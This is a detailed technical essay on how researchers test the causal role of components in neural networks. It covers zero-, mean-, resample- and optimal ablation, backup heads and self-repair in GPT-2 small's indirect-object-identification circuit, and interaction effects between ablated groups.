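Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained network to check their findings against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much lesions and other neuroscience methods reveal about a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a virtually identical version, the Atari games console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

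For each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, they forced the input high, which kept the transistor on permanently, and checked whether the system still drew each game's first frame. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 transistors each stopped two games when lesioned and 186 stopped only one. Lesioning any of the other 1,565 made no difference. (These published counts add up to one more transistor than the chip has.) Forcing a transistor on is closer to ablation with an extreme constant than to mean-ablation, and a less extreme value might have changed the counts.

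A researcher who knew nothing about computers might call one of the 186 transistors "the Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, and a game can depend on a transistor that isn't specialised for it. The label names the test that the lesion disrupted, but a claim about a part's role should name the operation it performs. Calling an attention head "the IOI head" would be the same kind of labelling. Saying that the head "copies the name it attends to" is at least the right kind of claim, and it also predicts what the head will do on sentences outside the IOI task.

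Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had been repeating one arithmetic operation at every step. The IOI task is closer to this, but a single IOI sentence still requires the model to handle grammar, detect a repeated name and choose which name to output.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. He objected that brains have far more redundancy, and that a chip can run any program while in a brain "the software is the hardware". A trained transformer looks more like the brain in both respects. Its weights are its program, so a head could be specialised for a task in a way that a transistor could not. But its redundancy makes an ablation that has no effect harder to interpret, without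 making one that lowers performance any easier to interpret.

The size of the part matters too. In Brown's (2014) parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display. This is a much better finding than the one about the Donkey Kong transistor, because a video card has its own function, but she still doesn't know how the card produces a picture. Attention heads also may not divide a network's functions as neatly as cards divide a computer's.

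### Double dissociation

Lesion researchers have a standard way of ruling out general damage, called a double dissociation. It uses two patients with opposite deficits. If one patient can no longer produce speech but still understands it, the reason may only be that speaking is harder, so any brain damage affects it before comprehension. A second patient who speaks fluently but understands little rules out this explanation.

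If both abilities draw on a single resource and damage only reduces it, the patient with more of the resource left should do at least as well as the other on both tasks. If each patient does better than the other on one task, the single-resource account is wrong.

The corresponding experiment on a language model needs two components and two tasks. *Interpreting Transformers* reports half of this experiment. Suppressing heads that Basile and colleagues had linked to countries made a model worse at geography questions but not at questions in other categories. The other half would require different heads whose suppression makes the model worse at another category but not at geography.

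A double dissociation involving head 9.9 would be good evidence that the effect of ablating it is not just general damage. It would not show whether the head copies the name or supports another head that does. Similarly, if forcing on one transistor in a microprocessor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and forcing on another does the reverse, the pair meets the definition of a double dissociation even though neither transistor is specialised for a game.

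### How much a drop should change one's mind

A test of a hypothesis is coarse when its result would be almost as likely if the hypothesis were false. Mean-ablation is often a coarse test of a claim about a component's causal role, and some invented numbers illustrate how this weakens the evidence.

Suppose a researcher suspects 100 heads of copying names, and 20 of them do, so the prior probability that a given head is a copier is 0.2. Ablation causes a drop for 90% of the copiers, which is 18 heads, and for 45% of the other 80, which is 36 heads, for one of the rival reasons in the table. Of the 54 heads that show a drop, 18 are copiers, so seeing a drop raises the probability from 0.2 to only 0.33.

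Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The prior odds are 1 to 4, and the drop multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.45 = 2, to give 1 to 2. The researcher might then test whether putting in the head's output from a sentence about Sarah pushes the model towards "Sarah". If 90% of copiers pass this test and only 10% of the remaining non-copiers do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9. It raises the odds to 9 to 2, and the probability to 0.82.

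A further test helps if the rival explanations predict different results for it. Repeating the ablation on new sentences would not rule out most of the 36 false leads, because if removing a head lowers performance because that head supports another, removing it will lower performance on the new sentences too.

With these numbers, a null result would be more informative than a drop. Only 2 of the 46 heads that show no drop are copiers, so a null result lowers the probability that a head is a copier to 0.04. But if backup heads hide the effect and only 60% of copiers show a drop, then 8 of the 52 heads with no drop are copiers. The probability is then 0.15, only slightly below its starting value.

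### Causal language in published studies

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The bottom rung covers associations, such as those shown by an accurate probe. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions. The top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened on one particular input if an activation had been different.

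One of their examples is head 9.6, another name mover. If replacing its output with its output from a prompt with swapped names changes the model's answer, a researcher may say that intervening on the head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions. This result does not justify saying that head 9.6 is the IOI mechanism or that the finding will hold for all similar prompts.

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input and requires a model of what stays fixed. This seems too strict in one respect for a transformer. The input and the weights determine every activation, so a researcher can rerun the network on the same sentence with the average in place to find out what it would have done. But the rerun can't show whether removing the head's contribution in another way would have had the same effect, or whether the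 network was missing the name or something else.

They also ran a pilot study of wording, in which the language model Claude Opus 4.5 annotated 186 claims from 50 papers, with some human checking. A claim counted as middle-rung if it used a verb such as "mediates", and as top-rung if it used "encodes", "performs" or a phrase like "the circuit". Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung than the method could support (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). The average rate for papers on circuit discovery was 64%.

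The figure depends on how ordinary phrases are read. "May encode" counted the same as "encodes", and someone who writes "the circuit" may just mean the one they found. Reclassifying the claims that rested only on conventional phrases lowers the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues ask readers not to cite the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, which seems right because it measures how strongly papers word their claims.

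Lin and Liu instead audited ten papers, including the original IOI study, for identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect would establish the causal claim. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not address them explicitly. Five treated a measure such as an ablation effect or a circuit's performance as causal support without stating what connected the two, and three more did so partly. A single coder made these judgements on a hand-picked sample, so they show that the omission occurs in well-known work but not how common it is.

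Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in a follow-up has a dedicated section. However, the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section could appear, so the follow-up adds less than it appears to.

Lin and Liu want authors to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the IOI study, their list would include the assumption that patching does not activate parallel circuits. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with this concern. That is not quite fair, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name mover heads, a parallel route that opens when the name movers are ablated. Listing the assumptions would have put that discovery next to the causal claims it complicates.

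## Experiments that replace the same component in different ways

Researchers who conclude that head 9.9 contributes because overwriting it with its average lowers the score are assuming that later layers process the average as they would an ordinary activation. One way to test this assumption is to ablate the same component on the same sentences several times, changing only the replacement value. Zero-ablation, mean-ablation and resample ablation all remove everything the component carries about the current input, so if one lowers the score more than another, the difference must come from the replacement value rather than from lost information.

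This design compares replacements with each other. To find out how much of a mean-ablation effect comes from lost information, a researcher also needs a replacement that removes the information and does as little other harm as possible. Optimal ablation is an attempt at this.

### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Li and Janson begin by asking how well the model could have done on the task without the component. They distinguish two ways that overwriting an activation can hurt performance: deletion, which removes information that later layers would have used, and spoofing, which inserts wrong information. With spoofing, the replacement may cause later layers to process the sentence as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components carry and put the network in a state that never occurred in training.

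Suppose a model receives only two inputs, each with its own correct answer, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If a researcher instead inserts the activation from the other input, which removes the same information, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the loss is infinite.

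In a total ablation, the replacement A is independent of the input X, whether it is a constant or a random draw. Let g(a) be the average loss when the replacement is the constant a:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\left(M(X, a),\, M(X)\right)\right]$$

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction, M(X, a) is the ablated model's, and the loss measures how far apart they are. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes g as small as possible. No total ablation can have a smaller loss gap, and the proof is short. Because A is independent of X, we can fix A at a value a, average over the inputs to get g(a), and then average over the possible values of A:

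$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A\left[g(A)\right] \;\geq\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

An average of numbers is never below the smallest of them. The argument does not cover counterfactual replacement, which is only a partial ablation.

No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and adjusted it by gradient descent. They tested each replacement on the IOI task, applying it to GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers one at a time. The counterfactual prompts had the same wording but different, randomly chosen names.

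| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the best constant did a third as much damage as the mean. Both constants remove the same information about the sentence, so on Li and Janson's account the other two thirds of the mean's damage comes from spoofing.

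The average gaps look worse for mean-ablation, with the average under optimal ablation only about 9% of the average under mean-ablation. Large gaps count for more in an average, so the components that look most important under mean-ablation probably owe even more of their effect to the replacement.

Replacement methods agree more on how components rank than on how large their effects are. Li and Janson compare other methods against counterfactual replacement because it changes little besides the names, so the replacement is less likely to conflict with the rest of the input. Mean-ablation ranks the components similarly (rank correlation 0.825), while zero-ablation agrees noticeably less (0.590). Optimal ablation reaches 0.907, but counterfactual replacement is not a ground truth, so this figure shows agreement between two imperfect measures. Still, these results support using mean-ablation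 to shortlist heads more than they support treating the size of the drop as a head's importance.

### Objections to the best constant as a standard

A component can contribute to the model's output even if the model could have done as well without it. In the two assassins example, the dictator would have died without A's shot, but A still killed him. Suppose a name mover head copies the name and its output also suppresses a backup head. Gradient descent will favour any constant that activates the backup head. If it finds one, the optimal gap will be close to zero, even though the name mover did the copying in the intact run.

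Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms, because redundancy wastes capacity. But this argument is weak for the IOI task, for which Wang and colleagues counted eight backup name mover heads.

This affects how to read the missing two thirds. Some of the difference between the mean and the best constant may be harm that the mean does, and some may be help that the best constant gives. The two thirds is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the harm from spoofing by the mean. (The best constant may do some spoofing of its own, as Li and Janson note, if every value the component can take carries strong information about the input.)

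A large optimal gap is good evidence that the model uses variation in the component's output, because even the best fixed vector can't replace it. A small optimal gap is weaker evidence that the component contributes nothing, because the gap can also be small if another component compensates for its removal or if it contributes the same thing on every input. Mean-ablation can produce a null result for the same two reasons.

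One alternative is to zero random components during training (dropout), so that the network learns to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Zero-ablation would then delete information without spoofing. Li and Janson point out that retraining produces a different network from the one under study, and that dropout encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to tell what any one component does.

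*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, has since included optimal ablation among its replacements. It also starts the constant at the mean, then trains it for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the validation loss no longer improves. But it minimises the loss against the correct answer, whereas Li and Janson used the intact model's predictions. An ablated model can therefore do better than the intact one in *MIB*, for instance when a constant replaces a negative name mover head, so a gap of zero no longer means that the model behaves as before.

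### When zero and the mean disagree

Optimal ablation requires a separate training run for each component, and most researchers who check their choice of replacement compare only zero-ablation and mean-ablation. How closely these two methods agree depends on the model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in the five models whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero. Agreement between the methods in a Llama model therefore gives little reason to expect agreement in GPT-2 small.

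Ablating a component can have a large effect whether its activations are replaced with zeros or with averages. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that it had linked to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference within the variation between random subsets of the test. In GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP layer mattered most for recalling facts whether its activations were replaced with zeros, averages or activations from another prompt, though the size of the effect depended on the replacement.

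Subtler rankings vary more with the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the backup heads in the IOI circuit by measuring the effect of ablating each head alone. The probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head was between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads it had linked to reasoning with a set of heads from the base model. In early tests, mean-ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the study used zero-ablation instead. Its stated reason, to see what happens when a set is completely turned off, is fair. But choosing an ablation method partly because it separates the two sets makes the separation weaker evidence that they differ. Zero-ablation could separate them merely because their average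 outputs differ in size.

### An induction feature in Gemma-2-2B

A May 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the replacement. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12. The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the stream as a small number of active features. Feature 15289 responded strongly to induction sequences, which have the form A B … A, with B as the correct continuation.

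To find the head that drives this feature, the researcher ablated layer 12's heads one at a time on 2,000 such sequences, first with zeros and then with each head's average output over the same sequences. Heads 3, 6, 0 and 2 gave these results:

| Head | Change in the feature, zero-ablation | Change in the feature, mean-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
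| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Based on zero-ablations, the researcher had half-drafted a write-up of a circuit in which head 3 drives the feature. With mean-ablation, no head changed the feature by more than about 14%, and head 3 changed it in the wrong direction. The two methods agreed on a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing. Ablating head 6 reduced that feature by about 30% with either method.

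The feature barely changes as long as head 3's average output stays in place, and falls by more than half without it, so it seems to depend on something that the head writes on all of these sequences. This is a simpler explanation than the researcher's, which was that head 3 never outputs exactly zero in training, so the network reacts unpredictably when it does. That may be part of the reason, but only layer 12's MLP lies between the head and the feature, which leaves less room than usual for unpredictable effects.

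What does the null result under mean-ablation show, then? The researcher considered two explanations and leaned weakly, at about 60%, towards the first:

- Many heads each contribute a little, so losing one hardly matters.
- Several heads supply the same signal and any one of them is enough, so losing one doesn't matter at all.

Ablating heads one at a time can't separate these, because both predict little or no change each time. Ablating growing groups of heads could, since the feature should fade gradually in the first case and hold up until the last supplier goes in the second. (A backup within layer 12 would have to be active already. All the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them adds to it, so none can react to the loss of head 3.)

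A third explanation, at least as plausible, is that the head's average output still contains a signal that marks repeats, because every sequence has one. The same would happen with the duplicate token heads on IOI sentences. Suppose the percentages describe the feature's average activation over the sequences, and the head's output is averaged at the position where the feature fires. If the feature is linear in the head's output, mean-ablation then leaves the feature's average activation exactly unchanged, however strongly the head drives it. Replacing the head's output with its average over sequences with no repeat would be a fairer test.

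The researcher noted that the experiment covered only one model, one layer and one size of autoencoder, used artificial sequences, and did not include resample ablation. Retraining the autoencoder twice produced a similar induction feature each time, but the effect sizes come from a single run. The experiment is a good reason to distrust a circuit found using zero-ablation alone, but it is not good evidence that head 3 has nothing to do with the feature.

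### How unnatural the replaced activations are

People often prefer mean-ablation to zero-ablation because the mean seems closer to what the network normally produces, but whether it is closer depends on what one measures.

Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention takes a network outside its normal range. One can usually work out a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone produces a combination that no input would. They don't think this is a problem if later layers treat the replacement and the original as equivalent. An activation within the normal range can still mislead if it comes from another sentence.

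*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far activations diverge from natural ones under three other interventions: adding the difference between two class averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping a learned part of the activation between inputs. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. The paper calls this divergence harmless if it has no effect on the computation in question, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in normal operation.

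Their example of a pernicious case is a small circuit that takes four numbers and chooses class A if its score is positive. Class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the difference between the class averages to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5 and the circuit chooses A, as a researcher would hope, but the whole increase comes from a hidden unit that stays off for all four natural inputs.

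Grant and colleagues suggest one safeguard, which is to move the altered activation back into the region that can be reached by blending real activations. An average of real activations is already in that region, so the safeguard would never change a mean-ablation, but the average can still fail. In the same circuit, the average of the two class A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, just like class B. Each A input switches on a different hidden unit, and half of each is too little to switch on either.

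A check in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, has a similar blind spot. It flags a replacement activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the component's average, roughly the number of standard deviations, is above 2. The average always scores 0, so it is never flagged. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers before a final matrix expands them to 768. If those numbers followed a normal distribution, a typical real activation would score about √64, or 8, and practically none would score below 2. By this formula, the check would flag nearly every real activation while passing the average, which is unlike all of them.

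Replacing the activation with its mean moves it less than the other replacements do. Let V be the total variance of the component's activation and |m| the length of its mean.

| Replacement | Average squared distance from the original activation | Does the component ever produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | V | Often not |
| Zero | V + \|m\|² | Often not |
| Resampled | 2V | Yes, but on another input |

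Replacing an activation with one from a random input moves it, on average, twice as far in squared distance as replacing it with the mean (√2 times in length), because the original and the replacement both vary around the mean. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested whether this matters in a network that classifies images. In the smallest version of the network, they replaced the output of each of 12 blocks either with its mean or with its output on a random image. Resampling did significantly more damage than the mean in seven blocks and significantly less in none, even though it uses activations that the network naturally produces.

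Kousar and Zia also tested how much of the damage came from the size of the disturbance alone. Mean-ablation adds m − a(x) to the stream. They added the same numbers in a shuffled order, which keeps the size and location of the disturbance but breaks its link with what the block computed. Across the 12 blocks, the shuffled version lowered accuracy almost as much as real mean-ablation, with an average difference of 0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, real mean-ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version in a single layer. So the damage from mean-ablation can come mostly from a network's sensitivity to disturbance, but in some networks a good deal of it comes from losing what the component computed.

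Averages over a test set can also hide what a replacement does to individual prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied single neurons that help four language models judge statements true or false. They paired each statement with one of the opposite truth value and placed every replacement value v on a scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\text{midpoint} - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

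Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the statement and a(x′) is its activation on the partner. The dose λ is +1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 if it is set to the midpoint between the two activations, and −1 if it takes its partner's value. For activations of 3 and 1, replacing the 3 with an average of 2 gives a dose of 0, which removes the difference between the two statements. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which goes past the partner's value of 1.

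With equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean gives a dose of 0 on average. But if another pair has activations of 2.6 and 2.4, replacing the 2.6 with the same average of 2 is a dose of −5, far past the partner's value. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 under mean-ablation. Such a dose need not be an unusual activation for the neuron, since 2 is ordinary across the whole set, but for that pair the ablation does much more than remove the contrast.

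When a neuron's value is resampled from a balanced set of statements, about half the draws come from the same class as the original statement and change little, while the rest come from the opposite class and act as a full swap. A single draw per prompt can therefore make the same neuron look irrelevant on one prompt and decisive on the next.

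## Experiments that ablate components in groups

Varying the replacement tests only one of the assumptions behind the contribution claim. The claim also assumes that the rest of the network works as before when one component is ablated. If other heads compensate for the loss of head 9.9, ablating it will have a small effect whichever replacement the researcher uses. To detect such compensation, the researcher has to ablate several components together and compare the effect with that of each ablation alone.

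### A primary and a backup

Suppose a model has a logit difference of 3.0 on some task, and two of its heads can supply the answer. The researcher measures the score with each combination of the two:

| | Backup intact | Backup ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intact | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Primary ablated | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Ablating the primary costs 0.2, ablating the backup costs nothing, and ablating both costs 2.0. If the separate effects simply added up, the joint cost would be 0.2. The other 1.8 is the interaction effect:

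$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A,B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B) = 2.0 - 0.2 - 0 = 1.8$$

Here Δ is the fall in the score when the researcher ablates the components in brackets.

When each head is ablated alone, the primary has a small effect and the backup has none. But ablating the primary has an effect of 2.0 if the backup is already ablated, and ablating the backup has an effect of 1.8 if the primary is already ablated. Each head's effect grows by the same 1.8 when the other is missing, so the interaction effect cannot show which head performs the function in the intact model.

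Two different networks could produce this table. In one, the backup writes nothing while the primary is working and starts writing the name when the primary's signal disappears. In the other, both heads always write the name and a later layer needs only one copy, as in philosophers' cases of overdetermination. To tell them apart, the researcher can ablate the primary while holding the backup at its output from the intact run. If the backup wrote nothing in that run, the effect of the ablation rises to about 2.0, because the backup can no longer compensate. If it was already writing the name, the effect stays at 0.2.

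Interaction effects can also be negative. If one head detects the repeated name and another passes the signal on, ablating either one alone might reduce performance by 2.0, and ablating both would still reduce it by 2.0. The interaction effect is then −2.0, and adding the two single-ablation effects would give 4.0, twice the pair's actual contribution.

The choice of score can even create an interaction effect when neither component compensates for the other. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference and nothing else affects it. Ablating one head lowers the logit difference by 2 and ablating both lowers it by 4, so there is no interaction. If the researcher scores the same runs by the probability of the right name out of the two, the intact model gets 98.2%, the model without one head 88.1%, and the model without both 50%. Each single ablation now lowers the score by about 10 percentage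 points and the joint ablation lowers it by 48, which leaves an interaction effect of 28 points. The effect appears because the intact model's probability was already close to its maximum.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name mover heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three known name movers together, using averages over the sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with those heads ablated and identified the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the output.

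In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first mention of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subject of each clause. Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which rewards redundancy.

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a model trained without it, a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave the model prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated whole attention layers using activations from 15 other prompts.

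McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one raise the answer's logit more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. This compensation, which they named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, was only partial.

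Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on text from the full training distribution, replacing each head's output with its output on other text of the same kind. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was imperfect and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

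"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" identified two mechanisms that contribute to a model's compensation for an ablated head. One is the rescaling of the residual stream, which can magnify what is left when the head's output is missing. The other, which the paper calls anti-erasure, involves a few late neurons that normally cancel part of what the head writes and cancel less when the head is gone. Neither mechanism requires a spare head to take over the job.

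### Ablating the name heads in groups

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) used both mean-ablation and zero-ablation to measure interaction effects between three groups of heads in the IOI circuit: the three name movers, the eight backup name movers and the two negative name movers. The averages came from IOI sentences with the same template, so mean-ablation preserves any signal that a name is a repeat.

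On one template, the results resembled those in the worked example. Mean-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and mean-ablating the backups lowered it by 0.350. Mean-ablating both groups together lowered it by 1.869, about 1.06 more than the sum of the separate effects.

Erramilli then averaged over four wordings, each with the names in two orders. A positive interaction effect in this table means that ablating both groups together reduced the model's performance more than expected from their separate effects.

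| Groups ablated together | Interaction effect, mean-ablation | Interaction effect, zero-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Backups and negative name movers | about 0.50 | 0.52 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers. Mean-ablating the negative name movers alone raises the logit difference by 2.27, because these heads lower the logit of the name that the name movers raise. Mean-ablating the name movers alone lowers the difference by 0.30. If the effects were independent, ablating both groups would raise the logit difference by 1.97, but it rises by only 0.14. When the name movers are ablated, the negative name movers have much less to suppress, so ablating them as well has little effect.

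Ablating the name movers has a small effect partly because the model loses the suppression along with the signal. The published figures imply that zero-ablating the three name movers raised the average logit difference by about 0.12, so a researcher who zeroed only that group could conclude that the heads which copy the right name are slightly harmful. The interaction effects with the other groups are nonetheless similar under mean-ablation and zero-ablation, and their order was the same for every wording and name order tested.

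The single and pairwise effects did not fully predict the effect of ablating all three groups together. In Erramilli's experiment, the prediction was off by 0.32 with mean-ablation and 0.60 with zero-ablation.

The study also tested whether the interactions help predict ablations that were not used to fit the model. It mean-ablated 239 subsets of the 13 heads on one template and fitted a prediction from the number of heads missing in each group. Using only a separate effect for each group, the prediction was off by 0.386 on average. Adding the interaction between name movers and negative name movers reduced the error to 0.259, while adding the one between name movers and backups reduced it only to 0.377. According to Erramilli, an interaction that is strong when the group ablation removes every name mover and every backup at once can add little to predictions if the tested subsets rarely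 come close to losing both groups entirely.

### Scoring a component by how much its effect grows

Erramilli took the groups from earlier work. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, whose single-head rankings of the backups were little better than guessing, proposes a way to find them. The researcher names a primary set, such as the three name movers, and ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set gone. A head's score is how much its effect grows:

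$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ with the primary set ablated}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ in the intact model})$$

The effect size ℰ is the average squared change in the logits over the whole vocabulary, after subtracting any shift common to all of them. The average weights each token by its probability under the intact model.

A toy example in *Conditional Co-Ablation* shows why the second round is necessary. The primary path supplies a signal q, which is 1 when the path works and 0 when it is ablated. The output is q + (1 − q)·b, where b is the backup's activation. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so neither ablating the backup nor changing it slightly has any effect. These measurements can't distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component with the same activation. When q is 0, the output equals b and therefore depends entirely on the backup.

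The growth in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three primary heads, there are seven interactions: three with single primary heads, three with pairs and one with all three. The method needs only two ablations per head because it measures just the sum of these interactions. Interactions of opposite sign can therefore cancel.

In the paper's IOI experiment, zero-ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57. Heads were then ranked by a growth score, which is a head's effect after this ablation minus its original effect. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941. That probability was 0.665 for the best of the standard methods that use only the intact model, and 0.758 when the original effect was not subtracted. With mean-ablation instead of zero-ablation, the growth score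 reached 0.974.

To test whether any damage of this size would have exposed the same heads, the researchers took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much ablating them changed the output. Ranking heads by their growth after ablating these sets identified the backups no better than chance, with an average of 0.40.

They also tested whether the backups were silent or redundant in the intact model. Ablating the name movers roughly tripled the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their intact outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Without the backups' response, then, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by about 0.85, three times the drop from the plain ablation. This is good evidence that the name movers contribute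 more to the intact model than their own ablation suggests. The results also show that the backups, as a group, were already contributing before the ablation.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the ranking. Only four of the eight documented backups are among its top eight heads. Wang and colleagues identified the eight backups by examining the model after a knockout, which favors any score that is also computed after a knockout. A method that ablates nothing did almost as well, at 0.93, by finding heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers. The toy example rules out scores based on one component at a time in the intact model, but not scores based on comparisons between components.

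The signal was weaker in other circuits. The researchers compared the growth score with each head's share of the repair, which they measured by holding the head's output at its intact value. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Interactions inside a single replacement

Even the effect of replacing a single head's activation depends on what the other heads are doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two experiments on the same pair of prompts: an IOI sentence and a version with three unrelated names.

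The usual experiment runs the network on the IOI sentence but replaces one head's activation with its activation on a sentence with three names. The fall in the logit difference is the standard patching estimate of the head's effect. The reverse experiment runs the network on the three-name sentence and inserts the head's activation from the IOI sentence. The gain in the logit difference measures the head's effect when the rest of the network contributes nothing useful. If the components' effects were additive, the fall and the gain would be equal.

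For head 9.9, the effect is 0.294 in the usual experiment and 2.575 in the reverse experiment. The difference, −2.281, is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. Head 9.9 ranks only twelfth in importance for the task in the usual experiment but first in the reverse one. The duplicate token heads show the opposite pattern, with an effect close to zero in the reverse experiment, because their signal is useful only if other heads act on it. In both experiments, a head's measured importance depends on whether other components are intact.

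Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of this interaction depends on three things:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here δ_M is how much the head's output differs between the two prompts, δ_B is how much everything else reaching the same point differs, and H̄ measures the curvature of the later layers, or how far their response is from linear. If the later layers are linear over the relevant range, the interaction is zero no matter how much the prompts differ. When the researchers gradually moved six of the circuit's heads from the original activation to the replacement, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

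The choice of counterfactual prompt strongly affects how well the usual and reverse experiments agree. When the second sentence only swapped the two names, both experiments ranked GPT-2 small's heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509.

This decomposition does not apply directly to mean-ablation, because the reverse experiment needs a second prompt that produces the replacement activation, and usually no prompt produces the average. Researchers can still compute the interaction effect between two ablated components for any replacement, since it needs only the ablated runs. The same reasoning about curvature suggests that replacements further from the original activation produce larger interactions, other things being equal. Erramilli's figures do not follow that pattern consistently, since replacing activations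 with zeros instead of averages raised one interaction effect and lowered another.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads contribute more when the name movers are ablated, using replacements from the matching three-name sentence. Head 10.2's effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switches from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are ablated.

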